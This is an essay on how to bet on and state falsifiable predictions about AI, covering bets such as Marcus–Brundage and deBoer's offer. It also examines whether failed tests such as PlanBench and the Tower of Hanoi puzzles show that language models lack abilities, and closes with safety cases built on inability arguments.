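The odds a person will accept depend on both how likely they think the event is and how much they expect money to be worth to them if it happens. An observer who sees only the odds can't separate the two. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AI will transform the world by 2035, but thinks that money will be worth only a tenth as much to them if it does. To win $100, they should risk at most 0.8 × 0.1 × $100 / 0.2 = $40. An observer who assumes that money will keep its value would divide the $40 stake by the $140 total and conclude that they think the event is 29% likely.

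The distortion can also go the other way. A programmer who expects to lose their job if AI improves quickly may value money twice as much in that case, and so bet on rapid improvement as insurance. If they think it is 30% likely, they would accept odds that suggest they think it is 46% likely. A prediction market doesn't remove either effect, because its price comes from the same people's willingness to trade.

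In a bet on whether AI will destroy humanity, the optimist usually pays first, because the pessimist could not collect after winning. A commenter on the Barnett–Besiroglu offer described such a bet between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan pays at the start, and Yudkowsky pays him back with winnings if the world is still there on 1 January 2030.

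Such a bet is in effect a loan. If the optimist pays the pessimist $1,000 now and gets $2,000 back in eight years, the interest is about 9% a year. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 6% should do that instead, however sure they are of doom, because they wouldn't have to repay the bank if the world ended either. The optimist wants a higher return than they could earn by investing. So people make these bets only when the pessimist can't borrow cheaply, and someone may refuse because they have access to cheaper credit rather than because they doubt their own prediction.

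Having to put up collateral makes such bets even less attractive. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a bet that runs to the end of 2027, a critic argued that it made no sense to lock up twice the sum to have the money to donate now. The reply was that the only other loans available required cryptocurrency as collateral and cost about 10% a year.

### Prizes

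A prize is a bet in which only one side puts up money. Taelin's $10,000 prize for solving his A::B puzzle worked this way. Nobody had to find an opponent, agree on odds or hold the stakes, and entrants risked only their time. If Taelin thought there was a 1% chance he would have to pay, his expected cost was $100, and at 30% it was $3,000. A large prize therefore shows that the person offering it is confident, rich or keen to know the answer.

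A prize shows little about what the entrants believe. If an attempt takes $500 worth of work, a $10,000 prize is worth trying for at any chance above 5%, so many people may enter without expecting to succeed. If nobody claims the prize, the task may be too hard for AI, or the prize may have been too small for anyone capable to spend a week on it.

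## How to write a prediction about AI that can fail

A bounded prediction names a task, a threshold for success and a deadline, so people can check on a known date whether it came true. Few opinions about AI are this specific. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan summarizes his disagreement with Karnofsky about AI and the world economy in a few clear sentences. He then calls the summary "vague poetry" and gives the literal wording of the bet.

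Someone who predicts what AI will be able to do has to specify which systems count, what tasks they get, how well they must do, how much computing and labour anyone may use, how much people may help, the deadline, who judges, what happens in unclear cases, and how likely the predicted result is. Most people leave out several of these.

### A bet with careful terms

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person that American output per person would soon grow explosively. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest figure from a year or more before. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its break-even probability is 20%.

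The peak matters because it excludes recoveries from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and was back at 98 a year later, it would have grown 15% in a year, but people would still be poorer than before the recession. Under the terms, the population includes only human beings, in case official statistics ever count AI systems. The government revises its first estimates, so a result between 14.5% and 15.5% isn't final until the third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the agency stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides the bet, though the bettors haven't chosen one yet.

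The bettors could be this exact because government statisticians will measure the outcome. Nobody publishes a quarterly figure for whether AI can plan or write a good novel, so people who bet on those abilities also have to design the measurement.

### What goes wrong when a term is missing

In Carlini's forecasting questions, anything counts as an AI system as long as it gets no human input, so a language model may search the internet or write and run a program. A prediction that mentions only "language models" doesn't specify whether such tools are allowed. The two sides also need to say whether a company's unreleased models count. On Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, the market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* is based on a forecast by the researcher Richard Ngo. The market's creator expected to judge it on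 public models only, and warned that it might therefore resolve "no" even if Ngo was technically right.

If the tasks already exist when people bet, a system may have seen them in training. Barnett and Besiroglu addressed this in one of their seven events by counting a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad only if the questions were clearly not in the training data, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Betting on material that nobody has written yet is safer. Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* describes a $1,000 bet about the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. Three judges, whom the bettors agreed on beforehand, will decide for each paper whether an AI agent did most of the research from a single high-level goal.

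A prediction without a threshold is hard to prove wrong. One forecast in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* is that pure language models "will still make stupid errors", which a single error by one model would make true. Another is that driverless taxis will be available in fewer than half of the world's cities of more than 100,000 people, which someone with a list of cities could disprove. The market's creator planned to judge the outcome by "general consensus" and decided not to bet because that isn't well defined.

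The prediction also needs limits on money and labour. If it allows any amount, a company could put a hundred engineers on the test for a year, and a doubter who loses will say that the engineers did the task. If it mentions no budget, the doubter can insist on testing a cheap model with one careless prompt. Human help can also hide a system's weakness, because a person who is allowed to pick the best of many attempts may be doing the hardest part of the task.

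A deadline of "by the end of 2027" could mean that the system exists by then, that the public can use it, or that somebody has shown it passing the test. If a laboratory finished a model in November 2027 and released it in February 2028, both sides would think they had won.

Often nobody runs the test that would settle a prediction. On *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that he expected to lose his bet unless "something weird" happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks he had chosen. In that case he could have won while AI kept improving. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* had a rule for this. If no system had beaten the forecasters and nobody had published a negative result in the last three months of 2025, the creator would settle the market at his own probability that somebody could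 have beaten them with a pre-2026 AI and four months of one engineer's time. This prevents a lack of testing from deciding the question, but traders are then partly betting on the creator's opinion.

Precise wording also has a drawback, because someone can predict correctly and still lose the bet on a technicality in the rules. Traders have a rude word for such a person, which *Mantic Monday* explains. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) chose the revenues of three well-known companies as their test because anyone can check the public figures. Marcus gives himself about a 4% chance of losing, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil without a wider crash. Remmelt puts the same outcome at about 25%.

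### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus, who had never got a bet out of Musk, made one with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions.
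2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the New York Times, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
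6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

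Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so it must manage at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. The result depends mostly on these three tasks, which are the hardest to judge. Suppose each of them is 5% likely and each of the other seven is 95% likely. If the outcomes are independent, Brundage has only about a 10% chance of winning. If each of the three is 20% likely instead, his chance rises to about 37%.

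The bet doesn't define "Pulitzer-caliber". It can't mean winning a Pulitzer Prize, since only a few books win each year and others may be just as good. A reader of Marcus and Brundage proposed giving judges unfamiliar books and screenplays and asking which ones an AI had written. An AI's text would pass if the judges grouped it with the human award winners. This at least provides a procedure, but it tests whether judges can recognize a machine's style as well as whether the writing is good. "Paradigm-shifting" is even harder to judge, because it depends on what other scientists do later. Scientists took about fifty years to accept Wegener's theory of continental drift, and the judges of this bet have perhaps months.

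"Bug-free" is one of Popper's "there-is-not" statements. A judge can't establish by testing that a program of 10,000 lines has no bugs, although finding one would disprove the claim. It is also unclear what counts as a bug when a non-expert gave the instructions in plain language. If the customer forgot to say what should happen when two people book the same room, and the program books it twice, the judge has to decide whose mistake that was. Another reader of Marcus and Brundage pointed out that an operating system kernel is much harder to write than a copy of an ordinary website, and that 10,000 lines can do far more in some programming languages than in others. A judge could rule on a narrower version, such as that two professional testers spend a week on the program and find no case where it breaks a written requirement.

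Only some of the tasks include the word "reliably". The legal task doesn't, and a reader complained that a single lucky success might count. A system that invents a case in nine briefs out of ten still has about an 88% chance of producing at least one brief without an invented case in twenty attempts.

**The systems** may be tailored somewhat to each task, but the bet rules out a "completely bespoke system" for any one task, so ten entirely separate systems would not qualify. The bet sets no maximum number of systems. If five specialized systems did the ten tasks, the judges would have to decide whether they amounted to the general ability that the bet is supposed to be about.

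**The budget** is, "say", $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. That is far more than an ordinary user would spend and far less than it costs to train a leading model, so it roughly matches a serious attempt to adapt an existing system. But the terms don't specify what people may do in those ten weeks. The rule about human involvement prevents them from doing the work themselves for the books, screenplays and discoveries. The legal task has no such rule, so a lawyer could use the ten weeks to check every citation by hand. Presumably the two men meant the time for setting up the system, and they could have made that clear in one more sentence.

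The $1 million budget is part of an unusual clause about tasks nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage want to know whether a task is technically feasible by the end of 2027, so AI shouldn't fail it just because no company saw a commercial reason to try. The clause protects Brundage if a benchmark goes untested, but the judges may have to decide whether somebody could have produced a Pulitzer-caliber book for $1 million when nobody tried.

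The panel of judges has "broad discretion", and its members may consult anyone. Discretion helps with cases that nobody foresees. When a reader asked about films whose meaning people still dispute, Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept an answer of "hard to say" that gave considerations on each side. But the terms don't name the judges. The two men are supposed to agree on them, and there is no rule for what happens if they can't. The longer they wait to choose them, the better each man can guess which judges would favour him.

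The mathematical task is the only one that the bettors later gave a numerical pass mark. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis, who had originally framed the challenge, discussed a revision. AI now has to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that one can trace back to such libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors left that number "to be announced".

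They describe the change as softening or clarifying the challenge, and it does both. "Arbitrary proofs" would have let Marcus win this point with a single proof that depended on thousands of pages nobody had formalized. But 20 out of 20 is still a strict standard. A system that converts 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, and one that converts 99% would do so about 82% of the time. Allowing retries would make the test easier, since the proof checker shows at once when an attempt has failed. But the checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem is the one the paper proved, so somebody still has to read the formal statement.

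Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Marcus wins the bet, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Brundage wins. In their post, they rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. Anyone who thinks Marcus's side has more than a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9%, should take it, so Marcus's acceptance is compatible with nearly any opinion.

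The odds should mean more for Brundage, since his break-even probability is about 91%. But both men have pledged to make their donations whoever wins, so the result changes only which charity gets the money. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but to a charity he picks. Marcus and Brundage say the pledge reflects their aim of contributing concrete predictions to a public debate rather than making money.

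### The score in late 2026

The judges don't have to rule until the deadline, so the bet has no official score in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's solution to Knuth's open problem is relevant to the task about scientific discoveries, but it isn't a paradigm shift.

In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They can't all have thought that the separate abilities were far off, because forecasters on related Metaculus questions gave a 99% chance that AI would read novels reliably before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs by then. In September 2025, a related market on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* page stood at 28% for any AI solving more than four of the ten tasks that year. These figures predate the models of 2026, so they are poor guides to what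 an informed person should think now. But the arithmetic of the three "caliber" tasks hasn't changed, and it still favours Marcus unless the judges are generous about literature or science.

### What AI can do and what firms do with it

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer tried to avoid words like "caliber" by offering to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his reason, which was that economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas people can keep changing the criteria for something like AGI.

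The offer had 17 conditions, which Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces, and deBoer would lose if a single one was false on 14 February 2029. Among them:

- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- GDP, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level of February 2026.
- Labour productivity hasn't grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years.
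- Employment in professional and business services hasn't fallen by more than 35%.
- No single occupational category of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has lost half its jobs.

Alexander didn't want the bet on those dates. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him as saying that he expected AGI around the early 2030s and that it might then take a few years to affect the economy so profoundly. He said he would make the same bet for 2036.

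His reply separates what AI can do from how much firms use it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. If such a system appeared in 2027, employers would still have to deal with contracts, regulators and insurers, as hospitals do with software that reads scans. If they took five years to adopt it, deBoer could win his bet despite being wrong about what AI can do.

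DeBoer could also lose the bet even if AI had no effect. When people told him that his 18% limit on unemployment was absurdly high, he answered in a comment on Kling's post that the rate had been 15% only a few years earlier for a reason unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to choose limits that a different kind of catastrophe wouldn't break. The terms include no test of what caused a change, and a test that both sides accepted would be difficult to write.

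All 17 conditions have to hold, so the tightest ones matter most. One trader on Manifold thought the bet was pointless because an economy can grow by 10% a year for three years and stay under deBoer's 35% limit on GDP growth. But unless many more people went to work, that growth would break the productivity limit long before it reached the GDP limit.

The condition about jobs is the most likely to go wrong, because "occupational category" is ambiguous. The official classification has about two dozen major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, including interpreters and translators, whose work AI already does fairly well. If each category had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half its jobs in three years, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 2% with 24 major groups and about 55% with 800 detailed occupations. Kling noticed this problem and thought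 deBoer was rash to include the condition. Kling still gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six or eight years.

Traders roughly agreed with that estimate. In an archived copy of the page from February 2026, Manifold's market on the whole offer stood at 61%. By April, traders in a separate Manifold market put the job-category condition at 71%, the productivity condition at 78% and the GDP condition at 86%. Part of the doubt about deBoer's chances therefore came from an ambiguous word in his offer. He could have removed the ambiguity by writing "major group" or by excluding occupations with fewer than a million workers.

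### A contract for "language models cannot plan"

Suppose a doubter says that language models cannot plan, and a believer disagrees. They want an answer by early 2028, and they agree that rearranging stacks of blocks is a fair example of planning. Their first draft might look like this:

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| System | One language model that anyone can buy access to on 31 December 2027. It may write out its working, but may not run code or call another program. |
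| Tasks | 100 puzzles, each with 20 numbered blocks in stacks on a table. The model gets the starting and final arrangements in plain English and lists the moves, one block at a time. |
| Freshness | The believer names the model by 31 December 2027. The judge generates the puzzles at random after that. |
| Threshold | At least 80 correct plans. A plan is correct if every move is legal and the last one leaves the final arrangement. |
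| Budget | $5 of computing per puzzle, and two person-weeks beforehand to write one prompt. |
| Human help | None once the judge has generated the puzzles. The model gives one answer to each. |
| Judge | A computer scientist whom both sides name when they sign, and a named substitute. The judge runs the test in January 2028 and checks the plans with a short program. The two sides share the cost equally. |
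| Unclear cases | If the service breaks down, the judge repeats the affected puzzles. If the judge can't complete the test by 31 March 2028, both sides get their money back. |
| Probability | The doubter says 70% that the model will fail, and the believer says 40%. |

The midpoint between their probabilities is 55%, so the doubter can risk $5,500 to win $4,500. Each of them then expects to gain $1,500, by their own estimates.

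Memorizing answers wouldn't help with random puzzles, because 20 blocks can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways. The threshold of 80 out of 100 also makes a lucky pass unlikely. A model that usually gets 70% of such puzzles right would reach it only about 2% of the time, while one that gets 90% right would almost always pass. The believer may enter only one model, because if twenty different models of the 70% kind could try, the chance that at least one passed would be more than one in four.

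Before signing, both people should test the best model they can get on some practice puzzles. If the model passes, the doubter should choose harder puzzles or give up the claim. Barnett skipped this kind of check with the MATH problems.

The draft still has a loophole that favours the believer. A model can put every block on the table and then build the final stacks, so the doubter would lose to a method that a small child could learn. Suppose block A is on block B, block C stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on C. This method takes two moves, putting A on the table and then on C, when A could go straight onto C in one.

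To close this loophole, they can count a plan as correct only if no shorter plan exists. An ordinary search program can find the length of the shortest plan in advance, and the judge can discard any puzzle for which the recipe is just as short. The model then has to work out which blocks it can move straight to their final places and which it must first put down elsewhere to free the others. This test is harder, so both people need to repeat their practice runs and state new probabilities. If the doubter now says 90% and the believer 60%, the halfway point is 75%, and the doubter should risk $7,500 to win $2,500.

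The other loophole favours the doubter. The model isn't allowed to call another program, but the judge can't see what happens on a company's servers. Whatever the score, the doubter can say that the service secretly passed the puzzles to a search program, and the believer can't prove that it didn't.

The contract has to say who bears the burden of proof on whether a hidden program helped the model. The bettors could agree that if the judge used a setting that turns all tools off, according to the company's documentation, the result stands unless the doubter produces evidence of a hidden program within 30 days. A doubter who doesn't trust the companies could insist on a downloadable model, which the judge would run on a computer with no planning software. The believer should then ask for better odds, because the best downloadable model may be weaker than the best one that companies sell.

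## Whether failing a test shows that a system lacks the ability

If a language model fails the block-stacking test in the contract above, the doubter collects the money, but the model may still be able to plan. The prompt may have been unclear, $5 of computing per puzzle may have been too little, or the judge's program may have rejected correct plans. Anyone who concludes from a failure that a model lacks an ability has to show that such explanations are unlikely. This applies both to a critic who says that language models cannot plan and to a company that says its model cannot help anyone break into a power station.

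### How much one failure counts

Since John Locke, philosophers have listed the "argument from ignorance", which goes from "nobody has found any X" to "there is no X", among the fallacies. Oaksford, Bayindir and Ulrike Hahn point out that this may surprise scientists, who routinely draw conclusions from negative results. The psychologists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had explained the conflict by treating the argument as probabilistic. They say that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, add that the good and bad versions have the same form, so the difference must come from their content.

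As with any search that finds nothing, what matters is how likely the search was to succeed. For a test of an AI system, that is the probability *s* that the test would reveal the ability if the system had it. Suppose someone starts out 50% sure that a model lacks an ability, and a model without it always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model lacks the ability is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s)) = 1 / (2 − s).

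Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system lacks an ability. If a test would reveal the ability 60% of the time when it is present, a failure raises that chance to 71%. If the test would reveal it 95% of the time, a failure raises the chance to 95%. Failing a careless test that would reveal the ability only 10% of the time raises the chance to just 53%.

What a failed test shows also depends on how likely the ability seemed beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure that the model had the ability would still think it 78% likely after the model failed the 60% test. A doubter could agree with them about every detail of the experiment and still reach a different conclusion.

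Repeating a test provides more evidence only if the failures have separate causes. If a system with the ability passes 60% of the time and a system without it always fails, two independent failures raise belief in inability from 50% to 86%. But if the system fails because the prompt is misleading, running the same prompt again adds no evidence.

### No successes in a hundred attempts

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a system's success rate could plausibly be after a run of failures. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

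If a system fails all of 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 3%. A system with a higher success rate would fail all 100 less than 5% of the time.

The bound holds only for the model, prompt, budget and kind of problem that the testers used. On Taelin's A::B puzzle, a better prompt raised the success rate from about 10% to over 90%. Testers could not have discovered this by repeating the early prompts, however many times they ran them.

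Whether a 3% success rate is low also depends on how people want to use the system. A firm that needs a correct delivery plan every morning can ignore it. But somebody who can make 100 attempts and recognize a success has about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

### PlanBench and "LLMs can't plan"

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has been testing language models on planning since 2022. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two standard planning problems: Blocksworld, which involves restacking blocks one at a time, and Logistics, which involves delivering packages. Its eight kinds of question include producing a plan, checking whether a given plan works, and changing a plan after something unexpected happens. A program generates the problems, translates them into English and checks the answers, so nobody has to judge whether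 a plan looks sensible.

The group also wrote disguised versions, replacing the normal names with misleading words or random strings. "Pick up", for example, might become a word that has nothing to do with blocks. Only the names change, so an ordinary planning program does as well as before. A model that relies on what it has read about blocks will do worse.

In February 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues) reported that models produced a working plan only about 3% of the time. A new version that May put the figure at about 12% for GPT-4, the best model tested. GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems, none with more than five blocks, and 26 of 600 in a version with misleading words. People did much better than the models on Blocksworld problems. The group took this as confirmation that "LLMs can't plan even in a simple common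 sense domain", at least without outside help. Its 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, suggested that the models were retrieving something like a remembered plan instead of working one out.

How good this evidence was depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to get the best performance a system can give. The group tried several methods, and its own results show how much they matter:

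- **Language.** With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 Blocksworld problems written in English but only 75 written in PDDL, the formal language of planning programs.
- **Instructions.** On the version with misleading words, GPT-4 solved 1 problem of 600 with no example, 26 with an example, and 54 when the example also explained each step.
- **Training.** GPT-3 solved 6 Blocksworld problems. After the group trained it further on other Blocksworld problems and their solutions, it solved 122.

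Further training raised the model's success rate from 1% to 20%, which Valmeekam and colleagues described as no major effect. That description is reasonable when judging whether anyone could rely on the model, since it still failed four times out of five. But the increase matters a great deal for deciding whether the model could do such problems at all.

A good prompt for one model can be a bad prompt for another. In a later round of tests, LLaMA 3 70B solved 76 Blocksworld problems when the prompt included an example and 205 when it didn't. For Gemini 1 Pro, removing the example cut the score from 68 to 3. A tester who used a single prompt for both would have badly underestimated one of them.

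Still, the failures were fairly strong evidence about GPT-4, though much weaker evidence about models that didn't exist yet. No prompt that the group reported got GPT-4 to solve much more than a third of some very easy problems. When they gave it a dictionary for translating the disguised problems back into ordinary Blocksworld, it solved only 10% of them. If it had known how to plan and merely been confused by the words, the dictionary should have helped much more.

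### Planning after 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Within about a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati had tested it on the same 600 Blocksworld problems for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). o1-preview solved 587, while the best earlier model had solved 376. It also solved 317 of the problems with misleading words, on which no earlier model in the same tests had reached 5%.

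The new model had clear weaknesses. The group wrote 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, and o1-preview solved 24% of them. When the group disguised the original problems with new random strings, its score on them fell to 37%. The group wanted to check whether the old disguise had appeared in the training data, but they also changed the prompt format, so either contamination or the new format could have caused the drop.

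The group also noticed that o1-preview seemed to have a cap on its hidden reasoning, which they said might be lowering its scores. Their own budget was a limit too, since the o1 experiments had already cost them $1,897.55. Outside critics often can't afford enough testing to find the best a model can do.

The title of this paper kept the old claim but narrowed it to exclude "LRMs", or large reasoning models. The group treats these as a new kind of system, although they guess that o1 has an ordinary language model inside. Popper would have allowed the change, because the group made it openly and explained that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 very differently. But people can learn little from the narrower claim about the models they mostly argue about today. The theorems about transformers don't support the broader claim, because they concern models that answer immediately.

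Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools, and a program checked every plan. They also ran Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that had won one track of the 2023 competition.

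| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

With that prompt, GPT-3.5 scored zero out of 360, so by the rule of three its success rate on such problems is below about 0.8%. The doubters of 2023 were therefore right about the models they had, but wrong if they meant that language models would go on failing.

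Gemini's written reasoning shows that in four of the eight domains it often recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memories of similar problems may have helped. If recognition explained most of its success, disguising the names should have hurt its performance far more in the other four domains. But it solved a net seven fewer problems in each group.

Gemini also has weaknesses as a planner. It solved 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table first, the shortcut that the contract above had to exclude. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say that conventional programs still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

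Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 problems unsolved with half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory for each. People would attribute those failures to the limits on time and memory, not to an inability to plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) likewise treat the 74 of 200 Blocksworld problems that their own search program failed to solve within its budget as unlabelled, not as impossible. A language model's failure within a budget should not be taken to show that it lacks the ability either, unless there is evidence that a larger budget would not have helped.

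Debnath and colleagues also show why a failure may reflect a problem's wording more than a system's ability to plan. They replaced more and more of the names in Blocksworld problems, leaving the puzzles themselves unchanged. The share of valid plans from a language model fell from 67.5% to 40%, and the model never refused to try. A person might also do worse if somebody renamed every action, but a planning program wouldn't. The model could plan in some sense, since it solved most of the ordinary problems, but its ability depended partly on familiar words.

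### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published the experiments behind Marcus's remark about the Tower of Hanoi. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

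Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and collapsed to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight discs. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. As Marcus reported, giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that their puzzles covered only a narrow range of reasoning.

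Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The paper attributes most of the failures to the tests.

The length of the answer may explain some of the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move. Twelve discs then need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the token limit. But eight discs take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models' accuracy collapses long before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short because full ones would be tedious, a reason that appeared in one model's output. This can't explain all the failures either, since Shojaee and colleagues also found wrong moves. With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake at around move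 100.

In the River Crossing puzzle, several actors, each with their own agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored every answer as a failure. Those failures are not evidence about the models' abilities. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the mistake in the test invalidates only part of the evidence.

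Whether a system passes a test can depend on the form of answer the test requires. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, though he admits that he ran too few trials for a proper statistical analysis. The standard program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it could carry out the 32,767 moves by itself. Lawsen's result refutes the claim that models cannot solve the puzzle with a computer to hand, but it is little evidence about whether they can follow a long procedure without making a mistake.

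Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To take away the problem of long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and gave the model the current position before each request. It still struggled at around eight discs. When they had two copies of the model take turns, the results got worse, and the copies often moved discs back and forth without getting anywhere. This is good evidence that answer length wasn't the only cause, although they ran just ten trials at each size. Even ten failures out of ten would leave room for a success rate of about 26%. (The approximation 3/*n* gives 30% here, because it works less well for small *n*.)

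On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues left out the impossible cases. These puzzles are long but easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 moves. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where the pairs have to split up. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and a tester who only makes puzzles bigger may miss a model's weakness.

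A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if it hasn't reached a fundamental limit. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 28% chance of a perfect solution with seven discs, 8% with eight and under 1% with nine. A constant error rate doesn't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues saw, such as the shorter reasoning on harder puzzles, or Claude failing earlier with twelve discs than with ten. But a graph that shows only how often the whole solution is correct isn't enough to distinguish a fundamental limit from occasional mistakes.

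### When the developer says "it can't"

In these disputes, the doubters said that a model couldn't do something, and its defenders blamed the test. The roles change when the ability is dangerous, because a developer who wants to release a model may say that it is too weak to help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. Like "language models cannot plan", this is a claim of inability, and failed tests support it only to the extent that they would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

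Engineers in other dangerous industries put such arguments into a document called a safety case. It gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and engineers update it until the system goes out of service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for a current AI model that rests on an "inability argument". Its main claim is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The sketch divides this claim into several red lines, each a specific dangerous capability, and gives evidence that the model hasn't crossed them. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient.

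Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, worked out a version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). A developer fills it in by moving from the general claim down to test results. An invented example shows how the steps fit together:

1. The main claim is that the model doesn't create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
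2. A risk model describes one way in which it could, such as a criminal with little training using it to break into a hospital's network.
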